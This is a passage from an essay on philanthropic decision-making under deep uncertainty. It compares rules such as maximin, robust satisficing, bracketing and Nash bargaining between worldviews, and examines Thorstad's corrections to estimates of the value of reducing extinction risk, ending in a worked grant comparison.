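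The weights can be as hard to defend as the probabilities. Suppose that, on the funder's own scale, the vaccines score one point higher on track record and the pandemic project scores three points higher on the expected-value calculation. If the calculation gets 10% of the weight, the vaccines lead by 0.6 points. If it gets 50%, the project leads by one point. A funder who can't say whether the right weight is above or below 25% can't rank the two. The cap limits how much the calculation can shift the overall scores, but that shift can still change the decision.

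Greaves describes a sceptic who rejects imprecise probabilities altogether and says that a rational person settles on a probability, by whatever means, and then maximises expected value. She thinks the sceptic may be right. Mogensen calls this view the "Naïve Response" because it understates how little anyone knows. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, takes a middle position and treats the problem as one of fragile probabilities, meaning best guesses that further evidence could easily change.

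Lowering the best guess from 51% to 49% changes the pandemic project's expected value from two million lives saved to two million lost, so it would be unwise to put much trust in an answer based on a single number. If the guess is fragile, the funder may do better to pay for research into how such projects backfire before paying for the project itself.

Greaves also questions how much cluelessness should bother anyone. People choose degree courses, have children and give up caffeine without an agreed way to weigh the arguments, and most accept that the choice is partly arbitrary. She suggests that either donors worry too much about the same predicament or something else explains their discomfort.

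### Choosing by the worst function

The maximality rule often leaves the funder with several permissible options. Maximin usually leaves one, the option whose lowest expected value on any function in the set is highest. The pandemic project's lowest value is a loss of 10 million lives and the vaccines' is a gain of 220, so the funder chooses the vaccines. But in the example of the nets and the wish, the lowest values are −60 for the nets and 6 for the wish, so the donor should pay for the wish.

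Maximin does better than maximality in one kind of case, which Mogensen takes from the philosopher Adam Elga. One bet wins $15 if a claim is false and loses $10 if it is true. A second bet, offered straight afterwards, wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. If the probability of the claim could be anywhere from 20% to 80%, maximality permits someone to refuse each bet separately and so miss the guaranteed $5. Someone who uses maximin and plans ahead will accept both.

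Mogensen's main objection is that maximin requires people to act as if the worst estimate for each option were correct. He thinks that much pessimism may be rationally permissible but surely isn't required. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, add that the rule ignores everything between the extremes. If two policies do equally badly on the worst probability function, maximin ranks them equally even if one does much better on all the moderate ones.

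As with risk-weighted utility, the answer also depends on whether the funder applies maximin to the difference the grant makes or to how well the world goes. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% on the probability function where the project probably works, and 1% on the one where it probably backfires. The world then goes worse on the first function, whichever grant the funder makes. The project does more good than the vaccines on that function, so maximin applied to how well the world goes selects the project.

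### Looking for an option that is usually good enough

Robust satisficing gives less weight to extreme cases. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) describes it as deciding what outcome would be good enough, then choosing the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances. Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, recommend a rule of this kind for their method, robust decision making.

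Mogensen and Thorstad explain the method through a study of climate policy that David Robalino and Lempert published in 2000. The study used a computer model of people choosing energy technologies to compare a carbon tax, a technology subsidy and a combination of the two. The researchers couldn't defend precise values for many of the model's inputs, so they used a search algorithm to pick 1,611 plausible combinations. They then varied the five inputs that mattered most and measured each policy's regret, which is how far it falls short of the best policy in the same scenario.

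Adding a subsidy could work better than the tax alone if people's preferences differed and the new technologies either became much cheaper at scale or could become more appealing to people through use. The last step of the method is to search for scenarios in which the recommended policy fails and use them to design better policies. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, published by the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, gives the example of flood defences, where a first round of analysis might suggest a new arrangement of walls.

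A funder can apply the same rule to probability functions by choosing the option that is good enough on the largest share of them. Suppose the functions give the pandemic project anything from a 45% to a 60% chance of working, and the funder weights that range evenly. If the threshold for good enough is saving 200 lives, the vaccines pass on every function and the project passes on about two thirds of them, so the funder chooses the vaccines. If the threshold is a million lives, the vaccines never pass and the project passes on 63%, so the funder chooses the project. Mogensen and Thorstad find no guidance from RAND on where to set the threshold, and presume the decision-maker chooses it.

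Treating each probability function as a voter gives a reason to look for options that are good enough rather than best. If 60% of the voters prefer a tax with a subsidy and 40% prefer a tax alone, adding a second version of the subsidy may split the 60% evenly, so that the tax alone wins with 40%. This can't happen if voters approve every option they find acceptable and most supporters of one version of the subsidy would accept the other.

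The rule may rely on the precise probabilities it was meant to avoid. To say that an option passes on two thirds of the functions, the funder needs a way to measure shares of the set. If the measure represents how likely each function is to be right, the funder can average the functions to get a single probability. In the example, the average chance that the project works is 52.5%, which makes it worth five million lives.

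Mogensen and Thorstad reply that the functions needn't be rivals of which exactly one is correct, so a measure over them needn't be a probability. They aren't sure how many people this will persuade. Someone who counts scenarios, as RAND's analysts usually do, can't give this reply, because exactly one future will happen.

There is also little evidence that the method leads to better long-run decisions than the alternatives, because it is too new for anyone to have observed the long-term effects of policies chosen with it.

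### Setting aside the effects whose direction is unknown

Many people would give to the malaria charity because they know it saves children and have no idea how it affects the distant future. Kollin and colleagues turn this thought into a rule called bracketing. The donor sets aside the people for whom it is unclear which option is better and compares the options for everyone else. In their example, the donor sets aside future people and compares the child saved by the nets, worth 10, with the child who gets the wish, worth 1, and so buys nets.

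The simplest version, bottom-up bracketing, considers people one at a time, which can lead a donor to choose a grant that is certain to do less good. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, so that heads could have any probability. Grant A gives Ann one extra year of life, and gives 10 years to Bob on heads or to Carol on tails. Grant B gives 20 years to Carol on heads or to Bob on tails. Grant B produces 20 years however the coin lands, and grant A produces only 11. But because the bias is unknown, it is unclear which grant is better for Bob or for Carol. A donor who sets them both aside considers only Ann, and chooses grant A because it is better for her.

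Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer top-down bracketing, which looks for the largest groups for whom one option is clearly at least as good. Here the largest such group is all three people, so the donor chooses grant B. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), a pseudonymous essay, still defends the simpler version.

Both versions can rank options in a circle. In this example, the same coin decides how many years each grant gives to Bob:

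| Grant | Years for Ann | Years for Bob on heads | Years for Bob on tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 20 |

It is unclear whether A or B is better for Bob, so A ranks higher because Ann gets an extra year. B beats C for the same reason. But C beats A, because Bob gains at least eight years however the coin lands and Ann loses only two. A donor who ranks grants this way might accept a series of trades that leaves everyone worse off.

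Kollin and colleagues answer that the donor should look at the whole series in advance, rule out any plan that would at some point require a clearly worse choice, and then use bracketing only among the plans that remain. This stops the exploitation, but they aren't confident that it is the best way to extend the rule, especially when the donor could gather information along the way.

The philosopher Brian Hedden has made a more basic objection to principles of this kind. He argues that a small extra reason can settle a choice when the other reasons for and against an option balance exactly, but not when nobody can say how those reasons compare. Kollin and colleagues think this begs the question, because bracketing is a proposal to ignore reasons that can't be compared. They defend the rule mainly by arguing that it gives sensible answers in cases like the malaria nets.

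Those answers depend on how finely the donor divides the beneficiaries. If the donor treats the saved child and the future as one unit, it is unclear which charity is better for that unit. The wish is then the only clear benefit, so the donor pays for it. Kollin and colleagues call for a fine division, into people or regions of space and time, which avoids this particular result.

For the pandemic project, bracketing removes the huge numbers only while the direction of the effect is unclear. If the chance of success is between 45% and 60%, the funder sets aside the future and chooses the vaccines. If research raised the lower figure to 51%, the project would be better by at least two million lives on every function, so the funder would set nothing aside and would choose the project.

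### Consequences nobody has thought of

Anthony DiGiovanni, one of Kollin's co-authors, argues in his 2025 essay sequence on the "challenge of unawareness" that research is unlikely to settle questions like this. *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, which invited responses to him, summarises his conclusion that evidence about the future is so poor that assessments of an action's total impact should be severely indeterminate. This applies to informal best guesses as much as to explicit calculations, so it also applies to a funder who weighs perspectives.

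Kollin and colleagues explain the reasoning behind this kind of view. A grant could affect the long-run future in many ways that nobody has thought of. A full estimate has to include them, perhaps as a single catch-all possibility. But nobody has a principled way to decide how probable the catch-all is, so the funder needs a wide set of probability functions. If the set is wide enough, the grant does good on some functions and harm on others.

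Greaves and MacAskill replied that no plausible amount of imprecision defeats their case for putting the far future first. For instance, they don't think any reasonable probability function implies that spending on AI risk saves as little as 0.001 lives per $100. Kollin and colleagues call this confidence unjustified.

Others argue that people can predict the long-run consequences of events that would determine the course of the future, such as extinction. But a funder also has to know whether a grant makes extinction less likely. The philosopher Simon Friederich, whom Kollin and colleagues cite, lists ways it might not. Cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence, research on dangerous pathogens could help people build weapons, and publicising a risk could give someone harmful ideas.

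A funder could also treat unknown consequences as Greaves treats those in the example of the old lady crossing the road. If nobody has any inkling of an effect, it seems as likely to be good as bad, so it doesn't change the expected value. This is reasonable for the part of the catch-all that nobody has any inkling of, but it doesn't cover Friederich's examples, where people already have specific reasons to expect harm. There, a funder has to judge case by case whether the reasons to expect good are clearly stronger. According to the competition's announcement, DiGiovanni's argument had received little public response and no definitive critique.

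### Dividing a budget between worldviews

All these rules assume that the funder can measure every outcome on one scale, such as lives saved, but worldviews often don't share a scale. For example, a funder may be unsure whether to count everyone who might ever live, only people alive now, or farm animals as well. Adding up value across these worldviews requires an exchange rate between their units, and moral philosophers haven't agreed on one.

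Bargaining doesn't require an exchange rate between the worldviews' units of value. Each worldview has a delegate, and the delegates have to agree on how to divide a budget *B*. The first delegate values each dollar spent on preventing extinction at *a* units, and the second values each dollar spent on global health at *b* units. The funder has credence *w* in the first worldview and 1 − *w* in the second. If the delegates don't agree, nobody spends anything.

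The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that bargainers should choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains. With the credences as weights, and x dollars going to extinction, the product is

(a × x)^w × (b × (B − x))^(1−w)

Taking logarithms doesn't change which x is best, and it turns the product into a sum:

w ln(x) + (1 − w) ln(B − x) + w ln(a) + (1 − w) ln(b)

The last two terms don't depend on x, so the funder can drop them and maximise w ln(x) + (1 − w) ln(B − x). At the maximum, moving one more dollar makes no difference, so

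w ÷ x = (1 − w) ÷ (B − x), which gives x = w × B

Each worldview therefore gets a share of the budget equal to the funder's credence in it. With $100 million and a 20% credence in the first worldview, $20 million goes to preventing extinction. This split does not depend on a, so it is the same whether a dollar spent on preventing extinction is worth one life or 10^30. Doubling a delegate's money adds the same amount to the sum whatever that delegate thinks a dollar is worth.

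Maximising expected value gives a very different split. Suppose both delegates count lives on a common scale, and a million dollars is expected to save 100 million lives through the pandemic project or 220 through vaccines. The whole budget then goes to the pandemic project if the funder's credence in the first worldview is above about two in a million.

One drawback of this protection is that discovering the future might be much larger than anyone thought wouldn't shift any money, which is what Wiblin disliked about capping the value of a space charity. The protection also works only between worldviews. If the first delegate maximises expected value, a mugger who promises enough could still take the whole $20 million, but no more.

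The match between credence and budget share also depends on the simple set-up. If the value of preventing extinction rises only with the square root of spending, while health spending has constant returns, extinction's share falls from 20% to about 11%. The share rises if the delegates' interests overlap. If the second delegate thinks that money spent on extinction also helps people alive now, and is half as good as money spent on health, Nash's rule gives extinction $40 million, because that delegate loses less from each dollar moved out of health. Rethink Priorities has also examined why bargaining might lead to shares that differ from the funder's credences.

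The outcome without an agreement, called the disagreement point, is harder to justify. Assuming that nobody spends anything simplifies the algebra, but a real foundation usually has existing commitments. Suppose that without an agreement, $60 million would go to health as before and the other $40 million would remain unspent. The delegates then bargain only over the $40 million, and extinction-risk work gets 20% of that, or $8 million instead of $20 million. A funder can pick either starting point, and its credences don't determine which is right.

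How the funder divides up the worldviews matters even more. Suppose the funder has 20% credence in counting everyone who might ever live, 50% in counting only people alive now, and 30% in a worldview focused on animals. If each has its own delegate, extinction-risk work gets $20 million. But the funder could treat the first two as a single worldview about human welfare, with uncertainty over whether future people count. If the delegate for that worldview handles the uncertainty by maximising expected value, the far-future term dominates, and extinction-risk work gets $70 million.

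Splitting a worldview into exact copies makes no difference, since the copies' weights add up to the original's. But funders who divide their budgets among worldviews must decide, before any bargaining, which doubts belong inside a worldview and which belong between worldviews. This decision is difficult, and it matters because large numbers still count inside a worldview but not between worldviews.

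Under bargaining, a small change in the funder's credence in a worldview moves only a little money, whereas moving the pandemic project's chance of success from 49% to 51% reversed the whole grant. If the funder can't say whether the credence in the first worldview is 5% or 40%, though, extinction-risk work should get between $5 million and $40 million, and Nash's formula can't narrow that range.

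## Calculations of what reducing extinction risk is worth

Within a worldview that counts everyone who might ever live, large numbers can still decide where the money goes, so their accuracy matters. Bostrom multiplies a reduction in the probability of extinction by 10^16 future people. This assumes that if humanity survives the current danger, it will be safe for the next billion years. The philosopher David Thorstad has calculated how the value assigned to the far future changes if the danger returns every century.

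### The same risk in every century

Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, starts from a simple model that he takes from Toby Ord. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, v. The probability of extinction is the same in each century, r, and nothing of value happens after extinction. Humanity survives one century with probability 1 − r, two with probability (1 − r)², and so on, which makes the expected value of the future

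v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r

If r is 20%, the whole future is worth only four centuries of human life. If r is 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later centuries as they were. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. If humanity does survive, it gets the value of this century, v, and then faces the same prospects as before, worth v(1 − r) ÷ r. These add up to v ÷ r, so the project is worth

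f × r × (v ÷ r) = fv

A project that cuts a 20% risk by a tenth, to 18%, is therefore worth a tenth of a century. Removing all of this century's risk would be worth just one century. The initial level of risk doesn't affect these values, because when the risk is higher, the same proportional cut prevents more of it, but the future being saved is expected to be shorter.

In this model, a higher risk doesn't strengthen the case for spending more on existential risk and can weaken it, though people who want to spend more often argue that the risk is high. If a project cuts the risk r by a fixed amount d instead of a fixed fraction, it is worth d × v ÷ r, which is a hundred times less when the risk is 20% than when it is 0.2%.

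The million-dollar project that cuts the risk by 10^-8 is of this kind. It saves a hundred million lives in expectation if we use Bostrom's population figure. If we instead assume a 20% risk in every century and ten billion lives per century, it saves 10^-8 × 10^10 ÷ 0.2 = 500. That is still more than the vaccines' 220, but an ordinary error could now reverse the comparison. If the project cuts the risk by 10^-9 instead of 10^-8, for example, it saves only 50 lives.

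### Growth and the time of perils

Later centuries might be worth more than this one, because more people could be alive and their lives could be better. Thorstad calculates what a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth if the value of a century rises in proportion to its number, its square or its cube:

| Value of the nth century | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
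| v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| n × v | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| n² × v | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
| n³ × v | 60.5v | 73,505v | about 75 million v |

The cubic case roughly fits a civilisation that spreads through space in all directions at a steady speed. Growth can make the project enormously valuable, but mostly when the risk is low, because at 20% per century humanity probably won't last long enough to benefit. Making the project's effects last doesn't help much at that risk either. With no growth, cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century is worth only five ninths of a century, and even cutting it by 90% is worth only 45 centuries.

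A high risk now and a very valuable project fit together best if the risk will soon fall and stay low. The astronomer Carl Sagan called the dangerous stage the "time of perils". Suppose it lasts N centuries, with a risk of r in each, and the risk then drops permanently to s. The project raises the chance of surviving this century by f × r. Humanity must then survive the other N − 1 dangerous centuries before it reaches a safe future worth v(1 − s) ÷ s. The main part of the project's value is therefore

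f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s) ÷ s

The part that comes from the dangerous centuries themselves never exceeds fv. For a 10% cut in a 20% risk, the total is:

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 27v | 3v | 0.1v |

At one point Thorstad's text gives 160 centuries for a later risk of 0.1%, but his table and formula give 16. Either way, the benefit is large only if the risk falls soon and by a lot. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who has that chance every day for a year. The first person has good reason to spend a lot on surviving the weekend, but the second will almost certainly die during the year anyway and would do better to spend the money on enjoying the time left.

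### Reasons to expect the risk to fall

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wise enough to handle its own technology. Thorstad finds little detail in this argument and tests two of the virtues Ord mentions, unity and patience. If nations acted together, each would consider the harm to everyone. But a nation with 5% of the world's people would already suffer 5% of the harm, so unity would give it at most 20 times as much reason to prevent extinction. Greater patience would also help, but voters might reject a government much more patient than they are.

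Thorstad takes Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 economic model more seriously. In this model, as people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so a society that used its resources optimally would move workers and research into safety until the risk fell towards zero. But the model assumes that the risk comes from consumption, whereas people who consider the risk high mostly worry about new technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a system that deflects asteroids from the Earth could also send one towards it. Countries also have a strong incentive to let others pay for safety.

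Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord estimates the risk from natural causes this century at only one in 10,000, compared with a total risk of one in six. A colony on Mars might do little to stop an engineered pandemic or a hostile AI system. Thorstad doesn't assess the possibility that a well-behaved AI system could end the dangerous period. This is a considerable gap in his case, because some of his critics rely on that possibility.

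### Three corrections to published estimates

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) applies similar reasoning to other researchers' calculations. *Ethics* published the paper in 2024 as *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*.

One mistake is to treat a small cut in humanity's total risk as a small achievement. For humanity to have even a 10^-8 chance of lasting Bostrom's billion years, the risk in each of ten million centuries has to stay below about two in a million. If the risk is now 20% per century, it has to fall by a factor of around 100,000 and never rise again. People alive today can perhaps influence the risk over the next few centuries, but have little control over it after that.

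Another is to ignore everything else that could kill humanity. In 2017 Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of extinction from biological threats by 1%. One of their three methods gave a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life saved, on the assumption that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. Suppose instead that the total risk is r per century, that biological threats contribute b of it, and that the programme works only in this century. It then adds 10^12 × 0.01 × b ÷ r years of life, and each year costs

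$25 × r ÷ b

With a total risk of 20%, the estimate of $18 to $50 rises to roughly $35,000 to $100,000. Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health programmes is about $100. The estimate would fall below that only if biological threats made up more than a quarter of the total risk.

The third mistake is to estimate the future population by asking how many people the Earth or the galaxy could support. Fertility has fallen below two children per woman in most rich countries, and the world population will probably peak this century. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if fertility settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. A project that cuts the risk by 10^-8 would then save 200 to 300 future lives, about as many as the vaccines, even if nothing else ever threatened humanity.

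Groups with high fertility might eventually reverse the decline, or technology might make it easier to raise children. Thorstad answers that fertility is falling quickly in those groups too, and that labour-saving appliances haven't stopped the decline so far. He accepts that nobody can be sure about population over such long periods. His correction also implies, oddly, that persuading people to have more children could do more good than preventing extinction.

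### How much credence a safe future needs

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog thinks these corrections are far too small to matter. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, he supposes a 10% chance that humanity could ever reduce the risk to almost nothing and a 10% chance that nothing else would kill everyone first, which together make preventing extinction a hundred times less valuable. But even after that reduction, if Bostrom's figure of 10^52 lives has just a 0.01% chance of being right, cutting the risk by 10^-20 saves an expected 10^26 lives. He argues the same way about population, where a 1% chance that people fill the available space lowers the estimate by only a factor of a hundred.

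The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell points out that 1% credence in a model with extremely high stakes is enough to make the expected stakes high, whatever the other models imply. Thorstad's finding that the arguments for a time of perils are inconclusive is therefore not enough to show that the expected stakes are low.

A safe future would have to be very unlikely for the vaccines to save more lives than the weaker version of the million-dollar project. With a constant risk of 20%, the project saves 50 lives. A one-in-50,000 chance that surviving this century leads to the full 10^16 lives would add 10^-9 × 10^16 ÷ 50,000 = 200 lives, and the project would again save more lives than the vaccines.

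Thorstad replied in December 2025 in a blog post, *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*. He objects to assigning a probability such as 1% to a strong claim without new evidence for it. Anyone can invent a future with huge stakes, such as one in which a dictator named Carol tortures everyone for a very long time, and most of these futures must be extremely improbable because they exclude each other. In the version of the time of perils that produces the largest values, the risk is 10% to 20% this century, drops by a factor of perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 within a few centuries, and stays low for a million years or more. Thorstad doesn't think it obvious that this combination of claims has a probability near 1%, or even near 10^-5 or 10^-15.

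He adds that each repetition of the same move lowers the expected value further. Someone who makes it for the time of perils, a huge population and fanaticism, at 1% each, divides the expected value by a million. With enough repetitions, the combined probability may fall below even a very low threshold for ignoring small chances, such as Monton's 5 × 10^-16.

Yetter-Chappell replied under the post that he had used 1% to illustrate how expected value works, and that he finds Carol's dictatorship much less credible than the time of perils. He is right about the logic, and Thorstad's original paper doesn't argue that the probability is tiny. But the logic doesn't establish how large the probability is, and a funder choosing between the weaker project and the vaccines needs to know whether it is above one in 50,000.

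*Extinction risk and longtermism*, another reply to Thorstad, offers some reasons to think so. The threat of nuclear war recurs as long as the weapons exist, but the danger from the arrival of artificial superintelligence may come only once, or never if superintelligence is impossible. A well-behaved superintelligence might also remove other threats. The reply suggests a probability of 5% or 10% that something will secure humanity's long-run survival. When a reader asked why it shouldn't be 0.5% or 50%, the author called the figure "just my subjective judgement".

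The reply also questions applying a single extinction rate to the distant future. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, used 0.1% a year, which gives humanity less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving for 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks that rate is at least ten times too high. Someone who finds annual rates of 0.1% and 0.01% equally plausible should put the chance of surviving 10,000 years at about 18%. Averaging the two rates first would give a chance of only 0.4%, which is too low because nearly all the chance of survival comes from the lower rate.

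In the simple model, however, a project that removes a fixed fraction of this century's risk is worth fv whatever the rate is, so uncertainty about the rate doesn't change the project's expected value. Its value does depend on whether the risk could be high now and low later, as it could be if superintelligence is a danger that humanity faces only once.

### Tarsney's epistemic challenge

The philosopher Christian Tarsney has built a model in which the future gets harder to influence the further away it is. He compares two ways to spend a million dollars. One is certain to produce 10,000 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to a year in full health. The other raises humanity's probability of surviving the next thousand years by p. He assumes that people then settle the stars in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light. Each year on Earth is worth six billion QALYs, and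 each settled star adds 300 million a year.

In Thorstad's simplified version of the model, some other cause can wipe out humanity with a constant probability r per year, which would cancel whatever the project achieved. The chance that the project still makes a difference after t years is e^(−rt), so its expected value is

p × the sum over all years of (value in year t) × e^(−rt)

The sum runs to 10^14 years, when Tarsney assumes the universe stops being habitable. The project is the better choice if r is below 0.000135 per year, or about 1.3% per century. At that threshold, the project breaks even with a p of only about 2 × 10^-14, so it doesn't have to be especially effective. The settled region grows with the cube of time, so the project's value is roughly proportional to 1/r⁴, and halving r makes the project about 16 times as valuable.

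Thorstad then assumes slower settlement. If people spend a thousand years developing each new colony before settling a star five light years away, they spread at only 0.5% of the speed of light. The risk then has to be below about 0.15% per century for the project to be the better option. He considers even this speed generous, since most stars may have no habitable planets.

Nobody knows r, and because the project's value depends on the fourth power of r, the lowest plausible values have a huge influence on the expected value. At Tarsney's original speed, the project is worth only about three quality-adjusted life years if r is 0.1% a year. But a one-in-10,000 chance that r is one in 100,000 adds about 33,000 to the expected value, more than three times what the certain option produces. The chance that r is that low and the project also makes the difference is around 2 × 10^-18.

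Tarsney concludes that the case for prioritising the far future is robust if funders simply maximise expected value and don't mind relying on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs. But on some plausible views about the world, the case depends heavily on those probabilities, so a funder who rejects fanaticism might reach the opposite conclusion.

### Rethink Priorities' comparisons

Rethink Priorities extended Ord's model in its 2023 report *How bad would human extinction be?* by varying how the risk changes over time, how long a project reduces it, and how the population grows. It found that preventing extinction has astronomical value under only a few combinations of assumptions. Rethink Priorities concludes that someone without much confidence in any one scenario can't have much confidence in any one estimate of that value.

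Another report in the series counts only the next few generations. On plausible assumptions, existential-risk work then competes with animal welfare work, and is probably no more than ten times as cost-effective as global health work. Counting the whole future instead gives factors of a million or more.

The organisation also built a cross-cause model, an online tool where people enter a range of values for each uncertain quantity and see the resulting range of cost-effectiveness for different kinds of project. In related work on risk, it studied how the ranking of projects changes when people don't simply maximise expected value. Some forms of caution about bad outcomes also give less weight to extremely good ones. With that kind of caution, a project that prevents a likely catastrophe could rise in the ranking, while one with a small chance of helping to fill the galaxy falls.

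People can also be averse to ambiguity, preferring bets whose probabilities they have good evidence for. This aversion counts against a project if plausible probabilities vary widely and the project's estimated value is sensitive to them, as is true of most work on extinction. Aversion to the risk of making no difference also counts against such work. Rethink Priorities therefore doubts that the riskier projects to prevent extinction would still look worthwhile under all these attitudes, even when their expected value over the next few generations is high.

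### Counting only people alive now

Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley argue that even governments that ignore future generations should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. Governments already use cost-benefit analysis to decide how much to pay for safer roads and cleaner air, and Shulman and Thornley apply it to preventing nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters.

The test can be easy to pass, as the million-dollar project shows. It saves 80 present lives in expectation, at about $12,500 each, about the same as the AI spending that Greaves and MacAskill consider. A government that counts only its own 340 million citizens would count 3.4 of those lives, at about $294,000 each. If it will pay up to $10 million to save a life, the project would pass even if it were 30 times less effective.

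Thorstad's corrections hardly affect this argument, because it doesn't depend on what happens in later centuries. In *High risk, low reward*, he accepts that some projects may be worth funding for the sake of people alive today. But the argument still depends on the estimated reduction in risk, which is as much a guess here as in any calculation about the far future.

A philanthropist also has to apply a harder test than a government does. The project is an excellent use of public money by the standard of road safety, but the vaccines save present lives more cheaply. A government that counts only present lives would stop spending once the cheap opportunities ran out, whereas someone who counts the whole future would continue even if the present generation had to sacrifice a great deal. Shulman and Thornley regard the government's lower limit on spending as an advantage, because a democracy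 could accept it, and they think such a policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one without that limit.

### Extinction risk and impatience

In *The Paradox of Doom*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) examine how extinction risk affects people's willingness to invest in the future. They assume that people discount the future only because they might not be alive to enjoy it. For a completely selfish person, the annual discount rate is roughly the risk of dying individually plus the risk of human extinction, and the two risks count equally.

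Someone who cares about their descendants can partly make up for their own mortality by having children. If births exactly replace deaths in a family, the discount rate equals the extinction risk alone. Having children can't make up for extinction because they would die too.

At an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, a benefit that arrives in a hundred years gets about 90% of the weight of an immediate one. At 1% a year it gets 37%, so an investment with that delay has to return 2.7 times its cost to be worthwhile. Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who recognise a higher risk become less willing to invest in preventing extinction, which makes extinction more likely. They offer this as one explanation of why societies spend so little on preventing catastrophes.

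Whether the incentive falls depends on how the investment reduces risk. The value of the future in their model has the same form as in Thorstad's, so a higher risk lowers the value of cutting risk by a fixed absolute amount, or by a fixed fraction in every year. It doesn't lower the value of removing a given fraction of this year's risk. The paradox therefore applies only to some projects, and it is no reason for a philanthropist to ignore a cheap way of removing most of an immediate danger.

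### Testing the inputs and choosing the model

Such models are useful for finding the assumptions that would change a decision. For example, the project that cuts the risk by 10^-8 saves 80 lives if only present people count, 200 to 300 if the population dwindles, and 500 if the risk stays at 20% per century. All these figures are within a factor of three of the 220 lives that the vaccines save, so a funder who gives no credence to a long, safe future would learn most by checking the 10^-8 estimate.

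These calculations cannot establish whether the risk stays constant or falls after two centuries. A 10% cut in a 20% risk is worth 0.1 centuries if the risk stays constant and 160 centuries if it falls, and we have only humanity's short history to test either assumption against.

Thorstad applies this doubt to his own results. If researchers overlooked three important factors in their earlier calculations, they have probably overlooked others, and the next correction could raise the estimated value of preventing extinction as easily as lower it.

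## One grant decided by each rule

Suppose a funder has $10 million to spend on one of two proposals. The case is invented, as are any figures without a named source. Programme A protects children from malaria and saves 2,000 lives at $5,000 each. Project B tries to prevent engineered pandemics, and an adviser guesses that it would cut the probability of extinction by 10^-8. In the earlier examples, a project achieved the same cut for $1 million, so B reduces the risk by a tenth as much per dollar.

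The price of A is realistic. GiveWell (2021, updated November 2025) estimates that its top charities save a life for $3,500 to $5,500 on average, depending on the programme. At those prices, $10 million saves between 1,800 and 2,900 lives. The cost rises as a charity runs out of the best places to work. In GiveWell's illustration, the first $1 million spent on bed nets saves lives at $5,000 each, and the next $2 million at $8,000 each.

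A's estimate is also a series of guesses, but researchers have data for many of them. GiveWell (2024) sets out the steps for a $6.4 million grant for malaria medicine in Nigeria, which it expects to save more than 2,000 lives. Each $3,000 pays for 2,189 monthly courses, enough to protect 498 children for a season. Without the medicine, about 4.1 people in the surrounding population would die of malaria each year, 2.9 of them during that season. Studies suggest that the medicine prevents 46% of the deaths in that season, or 1.3. GiveWell lowers this to 1.0 because its grant leads other funders to spend some of their money elsewhere. In September 2026, GiveWell still described its cost-effectiveness figures as "extremely rough". B's estimate depends on only two quantities, the cut in risk and the number of lives at stake, and nobody has measured either.

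### Expected value and the chance of doing harm

With 10^16 future lives at stake, B saves 10^8 lives in expectation, 50,000 times as many as A. If only the eight billion people alive now count, B's expected total falls to 80 lives, 1/25 of A's.

A funder who isn't sure which model to use can average them. If the funder gives the far-future model a credence of c, B is the better choice when

c × 10^8 + (1 − c) × 80 > 2,000

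This holds if c is above about 2 in 100,000. The threshold changes little if we replace the present-lives model with one in which ten billion people live in each century and the risk of extinction stays at 20% per century. B then saves 500 lives on the more pessimistic model, and the required credence falls from 1.9 to 1.5 in 100,000. If the constant risk is below 5% per century, B beats A even without counting the possibility of a long, safe future.

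So a funder who averages models and chooses A has to be more than 99.998% sure that the far-future model is wrong. The funder could more easily doubt that B helps at all. If B lowers the risk by 10^-8 with probability p and otherwise raises it by the same amount, its expected value is (2p − 1) × 10^8 lives, which equals A's when p is 50.001%.

Nobody can estimate p that precisely, but the funder may not need to. Starting from even odds, one weak consideration that favours B by 2 to 1 raises p to 67% and gives B an expected gain of 33 million lives. If the consideration instead counted against B by 2 to 1, B would have an expected loss of 33 million lives. Evidence about whether B helps or harms therefore matters more than anything the funder could learn about the price of malaria medicine.

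The 50.001% figure also depends on success and failure changing the risk by equal amounts. If failure would do twice as much damage as success would do good, B needs about a two-thirds chance of success. If p could be anywhere from 45% to 60%, expected value can't rank the two grants, and choosing by the worst probability function selects A.

### Adjusting B's estimate

Karnofsky said in his 2011 post for GiveWell that his adjustment also works on the logarithms of the quantities. That suits B, because its estimate could be wrong by a large factor in either direction. Suppose the funder's prior for a $10 million grant has a median of 100 lives and a standard deviation of one power of ten. A is then already among the best tenth of grants. B's estimate is 10^8 lives, with an error of s powers of ten, so the adjusted median is

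10^(2 + 6 ÷ (s² + 1)) lives

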